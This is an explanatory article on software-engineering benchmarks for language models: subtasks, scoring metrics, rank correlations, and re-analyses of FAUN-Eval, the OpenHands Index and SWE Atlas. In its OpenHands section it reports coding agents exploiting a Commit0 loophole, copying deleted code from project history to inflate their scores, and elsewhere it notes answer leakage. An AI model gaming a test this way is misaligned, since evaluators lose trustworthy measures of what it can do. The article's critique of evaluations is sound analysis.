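# Why language models rank differently on different software engineering subtasks, and what that means for benchmark scores

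## Subtasks of software engineering and how they are scored

Large language models now do a good deal of software maintenance. People usually compare how well they do it using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatically graded answers. The best-known benchmarks for this work give each model a single score, the share of reported problems it fixed.

Fixing a problem involves several smaller jobs: understanding the report, finding the faulty code, changing it, writing a test that would have caught the fault, and checking the result. A model can be good at one of these and mediocre at another. An *atomic subtask* is one such job, scored by itself, and a model's *capability profile* is the list of its separate scores across subtasks.

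### One bug, from report to merged fix

Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, includes two validators that check whether a new username contains only permitted characters. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that both accepted usernames ending in a line break. They compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` stands for the start of the text, `$` for the end, and the brackets list the allowed characters. In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. Grosse suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead, because `\Z` matches only at the very end.

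The project accepted the report, and a contributor, Ryan Schave, submitted a patch (a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add). A reviewer objected that the tests did not cover a line break at the *beginning* of a name. The reply was that `^` and `\A` do the same thing given how Django compiles this pattern, so the patch went back to `^` and kept `\Z`. The merged fix changed `$` to `\Z` on two lines of one file.

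Nobody would call this a hard bug, and it still took all five jobs.

| Subtask | What a model receives | What it returns | In the Django case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the report | The issue text, sometimes with logs or screenshots | An account of what is wrong and what should happen | Names that end in a line break should fail the check |
| Fault localization | The issue text or a failing test, and the repository | A ranked list of files, functions or lines | One file, two classes, one line in each |
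| Editing | The issue text and the code to change | A patch | `\Z` in place of `$`, twice |
| Writing a reproducing test | The issue text and the unrepaired code | A test that fails now and will pass after the fix | Submit a name that ends in a line break and expect a rejection |
| Review | The issue text and a proposed patch | Comments, or a decision to accept or reject | "No test for a leading line break" |

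The list closely follows the stages that *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew from a survey of 133 studies. The last stage is validation, in which a system runs tests or uses a model to filter its own candidate patches. A human reviewer does roughly the same for another person's patches.

Understanding the report is the difficult subtask to score, because it produces nothing that a program can run. It seems to be a separate subtask from localization. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave a model the correct location of each bug and found that adding a description of the bug's cause could raise the model's repair rate above what the location alone achieved.

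What counts as an "atomic" subtask is a matter of convention, as localization shows. The Django bug has one correct file, two correct lines and no correct function, because in Django's published source code the patterns sit in the bodies of two classes that define no functions. Of the twelve recent localization methods that Shi and colleagues tabulated, ten return functions or methods and only two return lines. *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification* (2026), however, calls anything coarser than a line insufficient for automated repair. A model might find the right file nearly every time but rarely the right line, and researchers could count this as one subtask or two.

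How localization can be measured also depends on the system's design. Chen and colleagues distinguish fixed pipelines, where a designer sets the steps in advance, from agents, where the model chooses at each point whether to search, edit or run something. In a pipeline, the obvious place to measure localization is the handover to the editing step. An agent may edit one file, run the tests, and only then move to the right one, so it has no equally obvious place to measure localization.

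### Scoring only the result

An *end-to-end benchmark* scores only the outcome of the whole job, not each subtask. The standard example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *SWE-bench* draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

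The model receives the issue text and the whole repository, on average 438,000 lines of code, and returns a patch. A script applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The fail-to-pass tests check that the patch fixes the issue, and the regression tests check that everything else still works. If every test passes, the issue counts as resolved. The benchmark's main score is the *pass rate*, the share of issues resolved.

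The Django bug is one of these tasks, labeled django-11099. Suppose two models fail it. The first edits the sign-up form and never opens the validators, while the second finds both patterns but writes a bad replacement. Both get a 0, so someone reading the results can't tell that the first model failed at searching and the second at editing.

Jimenez and colleagues tried to separate the two. When they gave Claude 2 the files that the reference patch edits, so that it no longer had to find them, its score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. When they also cut those files down to the edited lines and their surroundings, it reached 5.9%. The scores are now out of date, but supplying the right answer to one step and measuring how much the result improves is still a good method. The benchmark FAUN-Eval is more direct and scores three subtasks separately.

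Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In August 2024 OpenAI therefore released SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks it kept after software engineers reviewed 1,699. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the reviewers expected about 90% of the 500 tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half come from Django.

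At the end of 2026, SWE-bench Verified no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. As of September 1, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, and the company has archived the leaderboard as saturated.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting the benchmark in February. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The auditors found flaws in 82 of them (59.4%) that made success extremely difficult or impossible for anyone. Yet a model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. Leaked answers are a likely explanation. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the merged patch for the Django bug, including line numbers, when given only the task's label.

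OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to have a published audit trail.

### Kinds of score

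The strictest score is *exact match*, which is 1 if the output is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It suits questions with one short answer, such as the name of a file.

Localization usually produces a list, so researchers measure how much of the list is right. Recall is the share of the true locations that the model named, and precision is the share of the named locations that are true. A model that names one of Django's two validator classes, plus an unrelated class, scores one half on both. Top-N measures only whether a true location appears among the first N. A location counts as true if the reference patch changed it, but Shi and colleagues found that successful repairs do not always change the same places, so some answers that count as wrong are fine. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) concludes that exact match, partial match and consistency across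 runs capture different aspects of a model's behaviour.

Text-overlap scores give partial credit for resemblance to a reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, which comes from text summarisation, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. CodeBLEU adapts BLEU to programs by giving extra weight to the programming language's keywords and adding credit for matching syntax trees and matching flows of data between variables. All three take little compute, and none requires running the code.

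Pass rates on tests are measured by running the code. For editing, the benchmark runs its own tests on the model's patch. For test-writing, *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) runs the model's tests on the code before and after the reference fix. The model succeeds if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it, and no test fails after it. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) applies the same fail-to-pass criterion to 1,963 issues in several programming languages.

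By this rule, a test for a *trailing* line break reproduces the Django bug, but a test for a *leading* one, which the human reviewer asked for, would score nothing on its own because it passes both before and after the fix. Mündler and colleagues also found that performance on repair and test-writing is generally correlated, but not on individual issues, and concluded that the two are distinct tasks.

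Some outputs, such as review comments, have no single right wording and can't be executed. Evaluators can have another model grade them against a rubric, a written list of criteria, but that model's mistakes affect the score. Benchmarks can also combine tests with judgments of quality. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether the code works and uses several measures of whether it follows the conventions of the surrounding codebase.

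These scores can differ widely for the same output. Grosse's own suggestion, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, scores 0 on exact match because the merged line is `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. It would pass tests of behaviour, because the two patterns accept exactly the same names. Text overlap is a worse measure than either, because a model that returned the bug untouched would score nearly as well as one that fixed it. Counted by character, Grosse's correct pattern recovers 11 of the 12 characters in the merged one, and the original faulty pattern recovers 10.

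Tests are the best of these for judging a patch, but poorly written tests can misjudge it. In one SWE-bench Verified task from the Pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. OpenAI found that many valid solutions crash on that import and fail. It also found tests in SWE-Bench Pro that check too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Both are problems of *construct validity*, which is whether a score measures the ability it is named after.

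### Comparing models across tasks

A model cannot open files or run tests by itself. It needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a working environment, so its score depends on both the model and the harness. Vals AI measured GPT 5.5 at 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal harness that offers only a command line, and at 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex.

Comparisons often group models by how people can access them. An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, has parameters (the numbers set during training) that anyone can download. A *closed model*, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, is available only as a service.

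To say how far two tasks put the same models in the same order, researchers use *rank correlation*. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tasks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Vals AI splits its results by how long a human engineer would need for each issue. Those bands are slices of one job and not subtasks, but the arithmetic is the same. Here are four models on the shortest issues and on those of one to four hours:

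| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | Rank | 1–4 hours (42 tasks) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 94% | 1 | 74% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 93% | 2 | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88% | 3 | 52% | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 4 | 76% | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Three of the models keep their order, and one jump from last place to first is enough to make the correlation negative. (This is a hand-picked four. Across the whole leaderboard, models that do well on short issues mostly do well on long ones.)

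How solid is that first place? A pass rate comes from a limited sample of tasks, and its *standard error* is the typical amount by which it would vary with another sample of the same size:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the longer issues, √(0.76 × 0.24/42) is about 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 leads Grok 4.5 by 2 points, or one task. If Grok 4.5 had solved two more tasks, the two models would have swapped ranks and ρ would have been +0.4.

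## Ten models on three subtasks of issue fixing

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark FAUN-Eval in *A Real-World Benchmark for Evaluating Fine-Grained Issue Solving Capabilities* and ran ten models on it. They found that the best models differed from one issue-fixing task to another, and they called the models' competencies "inconsistent and imbalanced".

The newest of the ten models came out in July 2024, so the study is dated. It is still worth examining closely because the team published enough numbers for readers to test the claim, and much of the claim is weaker than it sounds.

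### How FAUN-Eval works

In August 2024 the team downloaded more than 800,000 issues and pull requests from 30 popular GitHub repositories. They kept only fixes in which one merged pull request resolved one issue and changed one source file. GPT-4o then screened the candidates for clear pairs of problem and solution, and two researchers reviewed its selections.

This produced two sets of 300 entries. The question-answering set covers all 30 repositories and five programming languages, while the localization and editing set covers only 17 repositories and four languages.

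The one-file rule keeps the tasks simple, but it also means that hardly any of these fixes can have come with a new test, because a developer who adds a test along with a fix usually changes at least two files. SWE-bench's method needs such a test. FAUN-Eval instead compares every output with a reference answer.

| Task | What the model receives | What it returns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | The issue's title and body | A reply to the person who opened the issue | Average of four text-overlap measures against a real reply |
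| Fault localization | The issue's title and body, and a tree of the repository's folders and files | The path of one file | Exact match with the file that the merged fix changed |
| Code editing | The titles and bodies of the issue and the pull request, and the file before the fix | A block of code to find and a block to replace it with | CodeBLEU against the merged patch |

The four measures for question answering are BLEU, two versions of ROUGE, and edit similarity, which depends on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions are needed to turn one text into the other.

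One of the fixes comes from Transformers, a library for running AI models, after a user reported a crash in its speech-recognition code. For localization, a model gets that report and a tree of 1,865 files, and has to return only `src/transformers/models/whisper/generation_whisper.py`. For editing, it gets that file plus the developer's note from the pull request, which explains that the crash happens when the recording is completely silent. Hu and colleagues say that the pull request typically provides the solution, so their editing task is closer to carrying out a described change than to working out a repair.

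The tasks do seem to depend on different information. When the team deleted the body of the issue from the prompt, localization scores fell by 36% on average for the two models with usable scores. Editing scores fell by only 5%, which is unsurprising when the pull request covers the same ground. (The paper's text gives the editing figure as 0.85%, but in its table that number belongs to the issue's title.)

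### The scores

Ranks are in brackets, and two models share the last place in localization.

| Model | Access and size | Question answering | Fault localization | Code editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.1376 (10) | 0.6500 (1) | 0.2604 (8) |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 0.1635 (6) | 0.5767 (6) | 0.2447 (9) |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | Closed | 0.1762 (2) | 0.5900 (5) | 0.3554 (1) |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Closed | 0.1826 (1) | 0.6400 (2) | 0.2750 (7) |
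| Mistral-large-2 | Open, 123B | 0.1393 (8) | 0.6067 (3) | 0.2889 (5) |
| CodeQwen-1.5-Chat | Open, 7B | 0.1662 (3) | 0 (9.5) | 0.3104 (3) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Open, 236B | 0.1565 (7) | 0.5933 (4) | 0.3512 (2) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Open, 16B | 0.1377 (9) | 0.1500 (7) | 0.1969 (10) |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Open, 33B | 0.1660 (4) | 0 (9.5) | 0.2917 (4) |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Open, 6.7B | 0.1653 (5) | 0.0067 (8) | 0.2795 (6) |

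(B stands for billions of parameters.)

At face value, the models' rankings vary greatly across the three subtasks. GPT-4o is the best of the ten at finding the file, eighth at editing and the worst at answering questions. Gemini-1.5-Pro ranks first on one subtask, second on another and seventh on the third. Six models rank in the top three on at least one subtask, but none does so on all three.

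### Correlations between the three rankings

These are the squared rank differences for each pair of tasks. GPT-4o, for example, is tenth on questions and first on localization, which gives 9² = 81.

| Model | Questions and localization | Questions and editing | Localization and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 4 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 1 | 36 | 25 |
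| Mistral-large-2 | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| CodeQwen-1.5-Chat | 42.25 | 0 | 42.25 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 9 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 30.25 | 0 | 30.25 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| **Sum** | **210.5** | **86** | **192.5** |

With ten models, n(n² − 1) is 990. Questions and editing therefore give

ρ = 1 − 6 × 86/990 ≈ 0.48

The same formula gives −0.28 for questions and localization and −0.17 for localization and editing. (The tie makes the formula slightly inexact for those two, but the exact method gives the same values to two decimals.)

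Ten models are too few to establish any of the three correlations. Two are negative, which would mean that models that do better at one task tend to do slightly worse at another. With ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 or more, in either direction, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The strongest of the three is 0.48 in size, and randomly shuffled ranks would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six.

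GPT-4o, CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder 33B also account for most of the disagreement between questions and localization (153.5 of the total 210.5). They include the only two models that scored zero in localization, for a reason that has little to do with finding faults.

### Zeros for talking too much

The prompt told models to return only a file path, but Hu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder 33B also included explanations. Exact match gives 0 to a correct path with an explanation attached, so these models' scores don't show how often they found the right file.

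Following the requested format is a different ability from fault localization. It is still useful, because a program that expects a bare path would break on these replies. A few lines of code that extract the path from each reply would have let the two be scored separately.

The two other low scorers, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B with 2 correct answers out of 300 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite with 45, may have had the same trouble. Prompt length is another possible cause. The FAUN-Eval paper lists an input limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) for the two older DeepSeek-Coder models, but *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives that generation's context length as 16,000. A tree of 1,865 files could well exceed 16,000 tokens.

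Dropping all four models leaves six, for which n(n² − 1) is 210. The squared differences now add up to 48, 28 and 40, so the correlations become:

| Pair of tasks | All ten models | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and localization | −0.28 | −0.37 |
| Questions and editing | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Localization and editing | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The negative values remain, so the formatting failures did not create them. Six models are even weaker evidence than ten, though, because a correlation must reach nearly 0.9 to pass the same test. The zeros affect only localization, so there was no reason to drop any models when comparing questions and editing. The ten-model figure of 0.48 is the better estimate for that pair, and it suggests that models tend to be good at both tasks or bad at both.

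The scores don't clearly separate the six remaining models. Out of 300 files, they found 195, 192, 182, 178, 177 and 173, so the proportions for first and sixth differ by 0.073. The standard error for GPT-4o is √(0.65 × 0.35/300), or about 0.028, and the others are nearly the same. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between first and sixth would be about 0.04, so even the best and worst of the six are less than two standard errors apart. Comparing the models task by task might separate them better, since they all worked on the same tasks. However, the 300 tasks come from 17 repositories and so are not independent, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

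A small change to the prompt can alter this order. When the team removed the issue's title from the localization prompt, first-placed GPT-4o fell from 0.650 to 0.640 and fourth-placed DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 0.593 to 0.640, which left the two tied.

Hu and colleagues also split the tasks into thirds by length and found that GPT-4o led Gemini-1.5-Pro on medium-length inputs and trailed it on long ones. They suggest that models may have different strengths at different lengths. With about 100 tasks in each third, the standard error is near 0.05, so leads that small will often reverse by chance.

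### Overlap with a maintainer's reply

GPT-4o's last place in question answering is the most surprising number in the table, and the least trustworthy.

In one entry, a user of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, complains that applying the `~` operator to an array of true and false values returns −2 and −1. A maintainer replies that the result is expected because Python treats True and False as the integers 1 and 0. A model could correctly answer that `~True` equals −2 in Python and recommend `np.logical_not`. That answer would arguably be more useful to the user, but it would share few words with the maintainer's reply.

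The top model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, gets a BLEU score of only 0.12. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models may be missing the key information in the real replies. They may be right, but low word overlap can't show this, because a good answer in different words would also score low. Long answers score low too, because they add words that a short reply doesn't contain. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Mistral-large-2 have the lowest scores, within 0.002 of one another and well below the other seven. If these three models tend to write long answers, that would explain their scores at least as well as a shared inability to answer questions.

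Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CoReQA*, came to a different order. They built 1,563 questions from GitHub issues and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. For accuracy, without any code from the repository to consult, GPT-4o scored 6.85, DeepSeek-V2 6.41 and Gemini-1.5 5.86. FAUN-Eval has the Gemini models on top, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in the middle and GPT-4o last. (DeepSeek-V2 is a close relative of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, not the same model.)

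The overlap measures seem to explain only part of the reversal. The same study also computed BLEU on a sample of 200 questions, which moved DeepSeek-V2 above GPT-4o, by 8.2 to 7.7, but left Gemini-1.5 last at 4.4. The choice of reference answers probably matters as well. FAUN-Eval uses what a maintainer wrote, while in *CoReQA* a language model wrote the reference answers from the issue and its comments. The grading model also tended to favour the one presented first when comparing two answers. Still, a ranking that reverses when the questions, references and grading change is weak evidence about which models answer questions well.

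FAUN-Eval's question-answering scores for the ten models match those in *Understanding Large Language Model Performance in Software Engineering* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) on all four measures, to the fourth decimal place. Yet that paper describes what appears to be a different benchmark, with 585,687 conversations that average 6.62 turns each. Two separate experiments would not match this closely, so both papers most likely report one set of runs. That leaves it unclear which questions the models answered, and the later paper can't count as a replication.

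### CodeBLEU and the editing ranks

*Excision Score* (2025) explains that similarity measures such as CodeBLEU remain in use because real codebases often contain code that does not compile or has no tests yet.

*CodeBLEU* (2020), which introduced the metric, reports correlations of about 0.97 to 0.98 with human scores on three tasks. But on code refinement, the closest of the three to bug fixing, exact match agreed better with the human scores.

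CodeBLEU's agreement with test results is much weaker. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports correlations between the two of 0.18 to 0.50 across four languages on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises. In *CONCUR* (2026), which covers programs that run several processes at once, some incorrect programs got higher CodeBLEU scores than correct ones.

As with the Django pattern, much of the resemblance can come from unchanged code. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) finds that unchanged code dominates the CodeBLEU score when the metric covers the whole function. It also examines a score that compares only the added and removed lines, under which a patch that changes nothing gets 0.

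FAUN-Eval reduces the problem by comparing patches rather than whole functions, but some of it remains because the patch format requires a model to copy out the code it wants to replace before writing the new version. The merged patch for the silent-recording fix has ten lines of code in this format, eight of which are already in the original file. A model could copy those eight lines, get the fix wrong, and still produce a patch that closely resembles the reference.

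Zhu and colleagues at DeepSeek ran five of the same models on two benchmarks that use tests. One is Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, from which they took 238 that need a change to only one method. The other is a set of 133 Python exercises from Aider, a command-line coding tool.

| Model | FAUN-Eval editing (CodeBLEU) | Defects4J (tests) | Aider (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.351 | 21.0% | 73.7% |
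| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.292 | 11.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.275 | 18.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.260 | 26.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.197 | 9.2% | 44.4% |

CodeBLEU partly agrees with the tests, since DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is near the top and the Lite version is last in all three columns. But GPT-4o, fourth of these five models by CodeBLEU, is first in one test column and second in the other, and DeepSeek-Coder 33B drops from second to fourth. The tasks differ too, so the metric may not explain all of these changes. Even so, GPT-4o's eighth place in FAUN-Eval is poor evidence that it was bad at editing code.

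### Size and openness

Hu and colleagues also concluded from their table that closed models do not always beat open ones and that larger models do not always beat smaller ones. Both claims are modest and probably true, but the examples supporting them are weak.

On open versus closed models, the paper notes that GPT-4 trailed Mistral-large-2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in localization. The gaps were nine and five files out of 300, respectively, which is well within the noise. The group averages are no more informative. In editing, the four closed models average 0.284 and the six open ones 0.286. In localization, the closed models average 0.614 and the open ones 0.226, but four low-scoring open models cause nearly all of that gap. The other two open models, which reliably returned a usable path, average 0.600.

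The main example of a larger model doing worse is DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which has 236 billion parameters but scored lower than its 33B and 6.7B predecessors in question answering. Those scores measure word overlap, which is a flawed measure of answer quality. "Larger" is also ambiguous here, because DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 21 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Zhu and colleagues. By that count it is smaller than the 33B model. The Lite version uses 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters, so by the same count it is smaller than the 6.7B model that scored higher in editing.

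CodeQwen, with 7 billion parameters, is a better example for their side because it beat both GPT-4o and the 123B Mistral model on questions and on editing. But those are the two tasks scored by resemblance, and its localization score doesn't support either side. General evidence on model size has to come from studies with more models and better measures.

### What is left of the claim

Different models lead on different tasks in the published table. The study's design can't show that this reflects "inconsistent and imbalanced" abilities, because each task has its own kind of score. When a model changes rank between localization and editing, the cause could be the change in task or the change in metric from exact match to CodeBLEU. Scoring the same edits by both CodeBLEU and tests would have helped separate the effects of task and metric.

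The evidence for GPT-4o's profile, the most striking in the study, is mostly weak. The model leads in localization by three files, its last place on questions depends on a word-overlap measure, and its low editing rank conflicts with its results on tests.

The evidence for Gemini-1.5-Pro's profile is stronger. It found files at least as well as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 but scored well below it on editing, as measured by CodeBLEU. It also trailed in Aider's editing tests, by 16.6 percentage points, or nearly three standard errors. The two benchmarks together make it plausible that Gemini-1.5-Pro is relatively weak at editing, though the first would not be enough on its own.

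The clearest difference is between the models that returned a bare file path, which got 173 or more answers correct, and those that mostly didn't, which got 45 or fewer. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large. The gap reflects a real difference in how the models format their answers, but the score is labeled as measuring a different skill.

Newer models have long since replaced all ten, so none of these rankings should guide a choice today.

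## How current coding agents differ across kinds of task

The models in FAUN-Eval answered each prompt once and had no tools. Developers now mostly use models as agents, and in 2026 several groups published benchmarks that run the same agents on several kinds of software work. Most of these benchmarks score results by running code or checking a list of criteria, rather than by measuring text overlap, which was the weakest part of the FAUN-Eval study.

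Many of the tasks, such as building an application, combine several subtasks, so a low score doesn't show which one went wrong. The suites can still show whether the same models score highest on different kinds of task.

### Five kinds of work on one harness

OpenHands, a company that makes a coding harness of the same name, launched the OpenHands Index in January 2026. The company looked at what users of its cloud service ask agents to do, picked five categories, and chose an existing benchmark for each. Every model runs on the company's harness, so they all have the same tools, though the harness may suit some models better than others.

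| Category | Benchmark | Task | Launch results, January 2026 | About three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue resolution | SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported issue in a Python project | Claude Opus 4.5 first, narrowly | Many models close together |
| Greenfield development (new software) | Commit0 | Rewrite the code that the benchmark has stripped out of a real project | GPT-5.2 Codex first, Claude Opus 4.5 second | Claude and GPT models ahead |
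| Frontend (the part users see) | A filtered version of SWE-bench Multimodal | Improve a web interface | Claude Opus 4.5 first | Claude Opus 4.7 first, GLM-5.1 near the top |
| Testing | SWT-Bench | Write a test that reproduces a reported bug | Claude Opus 4.5 first | Claude models far ahead |
| Information gathering | GAIA | Answer research questions with the help of tools | Claude Opus 4.5 second | GPT models first, Claude models strong |

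Of the nine models included at launch, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in three of the five categories and second in the other two. On issue resolution alone, OpenHands found only a small gap between Opus and each of GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, but Opus and Codex were clearly ahead across all five categories.

GPT-5.2 Codex was strongest on greenfield work, where it spent twice as long as Opus and succeeded much more often. Surprisingly, Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro on average. Flash did well on issues, greenfield work and testing but poorly on frontends.

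The greenfield scores needed correcting within a month. Commit0 removes most of a project's code and asks the agent to write it again, but the original setup left the project's full history in place, so an agent could look up the deleted code and copy it. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports what happened to five models when the team closed this loophole:

| Model | Before | After |
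|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which implies that the greenfield category has only 16 tasks. At launch, OpenHands highlighted the greenfield results of DeepSeek-V3.2, then the strongest open-weight model. After the fix, its count of completed tasks fell from five to three, so its apparent strength in this category was mostly due to the original setup. GPT-5.2 Codex completed eight, and its lead over the other four models looks real.

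By spring, *The OpenHands Index* (Michelini and Neubig) covered many more models and ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first overall, with GPT-5.5 close behind. Claude models were far ahead in testing, while GPT models led in information gathering, which is measured with GAIA questions that are mostly not about software. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, came close to the top on frontend tasks, where open models had previously done badly.

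The publisher has a commercial interest in such differences. OpenHands sells an enterprise version of the harness, and its launch announcement lists being able to switch models between planning, coding and review as an advantage over tools tied to one company's models. That advantage would matter less if one model were best at everything. To its credit, the company publishes its benchmarking code and full records of every run, and outside researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used those records to find the Commit0 loophole.

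### Questions, tests and refactoring

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark suite from the data company Scale AI, covers work that issue-fixing benchmarks leave out. Professional engineers wrote its 284 tasks for 18 open-source repositories. A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every required check.

| Part | Tasks | What the agent does | Checks by program | Checks by a judge model |
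|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase questions | 124 | Explains how a program behaves, usually after running it | The agent left the source code alone | The answer contains every required fact |
| Test writing | 90 | Adds tests for a behaviour that the existing tests miss | The tests pass on working code and fail when the code under test is gone | The agent listed its tests accurately, and they cover every required case |
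| Refactoring | 70 | Restructures code without changing what it does | Existing and hidden tests pass | The restructuring is complete, the old code is gone, and nothing else broke |

The program checks and the rubrics catch different faults. In one test-writing task, the benchmark replaces a function that processes e-mail with a stub that does nothing and returns 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test in which the correct result was also 0, so the test passed on the broken code, and the program check caught the faulty test. In refactoring, every model would score between 60% and 80% if only the tests counted, and the suite would barely separate them. Rubrics are needed there because the models differ in how often they finish the job, for example by deleting the old version of a function they have moved.

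Requiring every item also widens the gaps between models' scores. The codebase questions have about ten rubric items each. If one model gets each item right 95% of the time and another 90%, independently, they would solve 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% and 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the tasks, so a gap of 5 points per item becomes a gap of 25 points in the score. A large gap in SWE Atlas can therefore come from a small difference in thoroughness, although the rule doesn't favour any model. The three parts' scores also can't be compared directly, because test writing and refactoring have about 17 items per task.

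Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models on mini-SWE-agent, a minimal command-line harness. These are the average percentages solved over three attempts, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Codebase questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.0 (2) | 43.3 (1) | 38.6 (1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3 (1) | 40.0 (2) | 38.5 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.0 (3) | 36.1 (3) | 29.6 (4) |
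| GLM 5 | 20.5 (4) | 28.7 (6) | 24.2 (5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5 (5) | 29.8 (5) | 34.0 (3) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.1 (6) | 25.8 (7) | 21.0 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10.3 (7) | 18.6 (8) | 19.5 (7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2 (8) | 30.3 (4) | 10.0 (8) |

The rank correlations are 0.71 between questions and tests, 0.90 between questions and refactoring, and 0.71 between tests and refactoring. In FAUN-Eval, the strongest of the three correlations was 0.48, and the other two were negative. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which ranks last on questions and refactoring but fourth on test writing. Without it, the two lower correlations rise to 0.93 and 0.96.

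Flash's fourth place on tests is weak evidence that it is better at them, because it leads GLM 5 by less than 2 points. The change relative to MiniMax M2.5 is stronger evidence. Flash trails MiniMax by 2 points on questions and by almost 10 on refactoring, but leads it by nearly 12 on tests. Flash also did well at testing in the OpenHands Index, which uses a different benchmark and harness, so a real strength is more likely.

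Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are also uneven. It trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.5 points on codebase questions but scores slightly higher on refactoring. The models that do best on the questions tend to run the program a lot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may do this too little. One question asks why an e-mail forwarding service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user, and a full answer needs three observations of the running service. Both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 failed this task. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code. GPT-5.4 set up a database, sent four test replies and made two of the observations, but never tried a reply with no matching contact.

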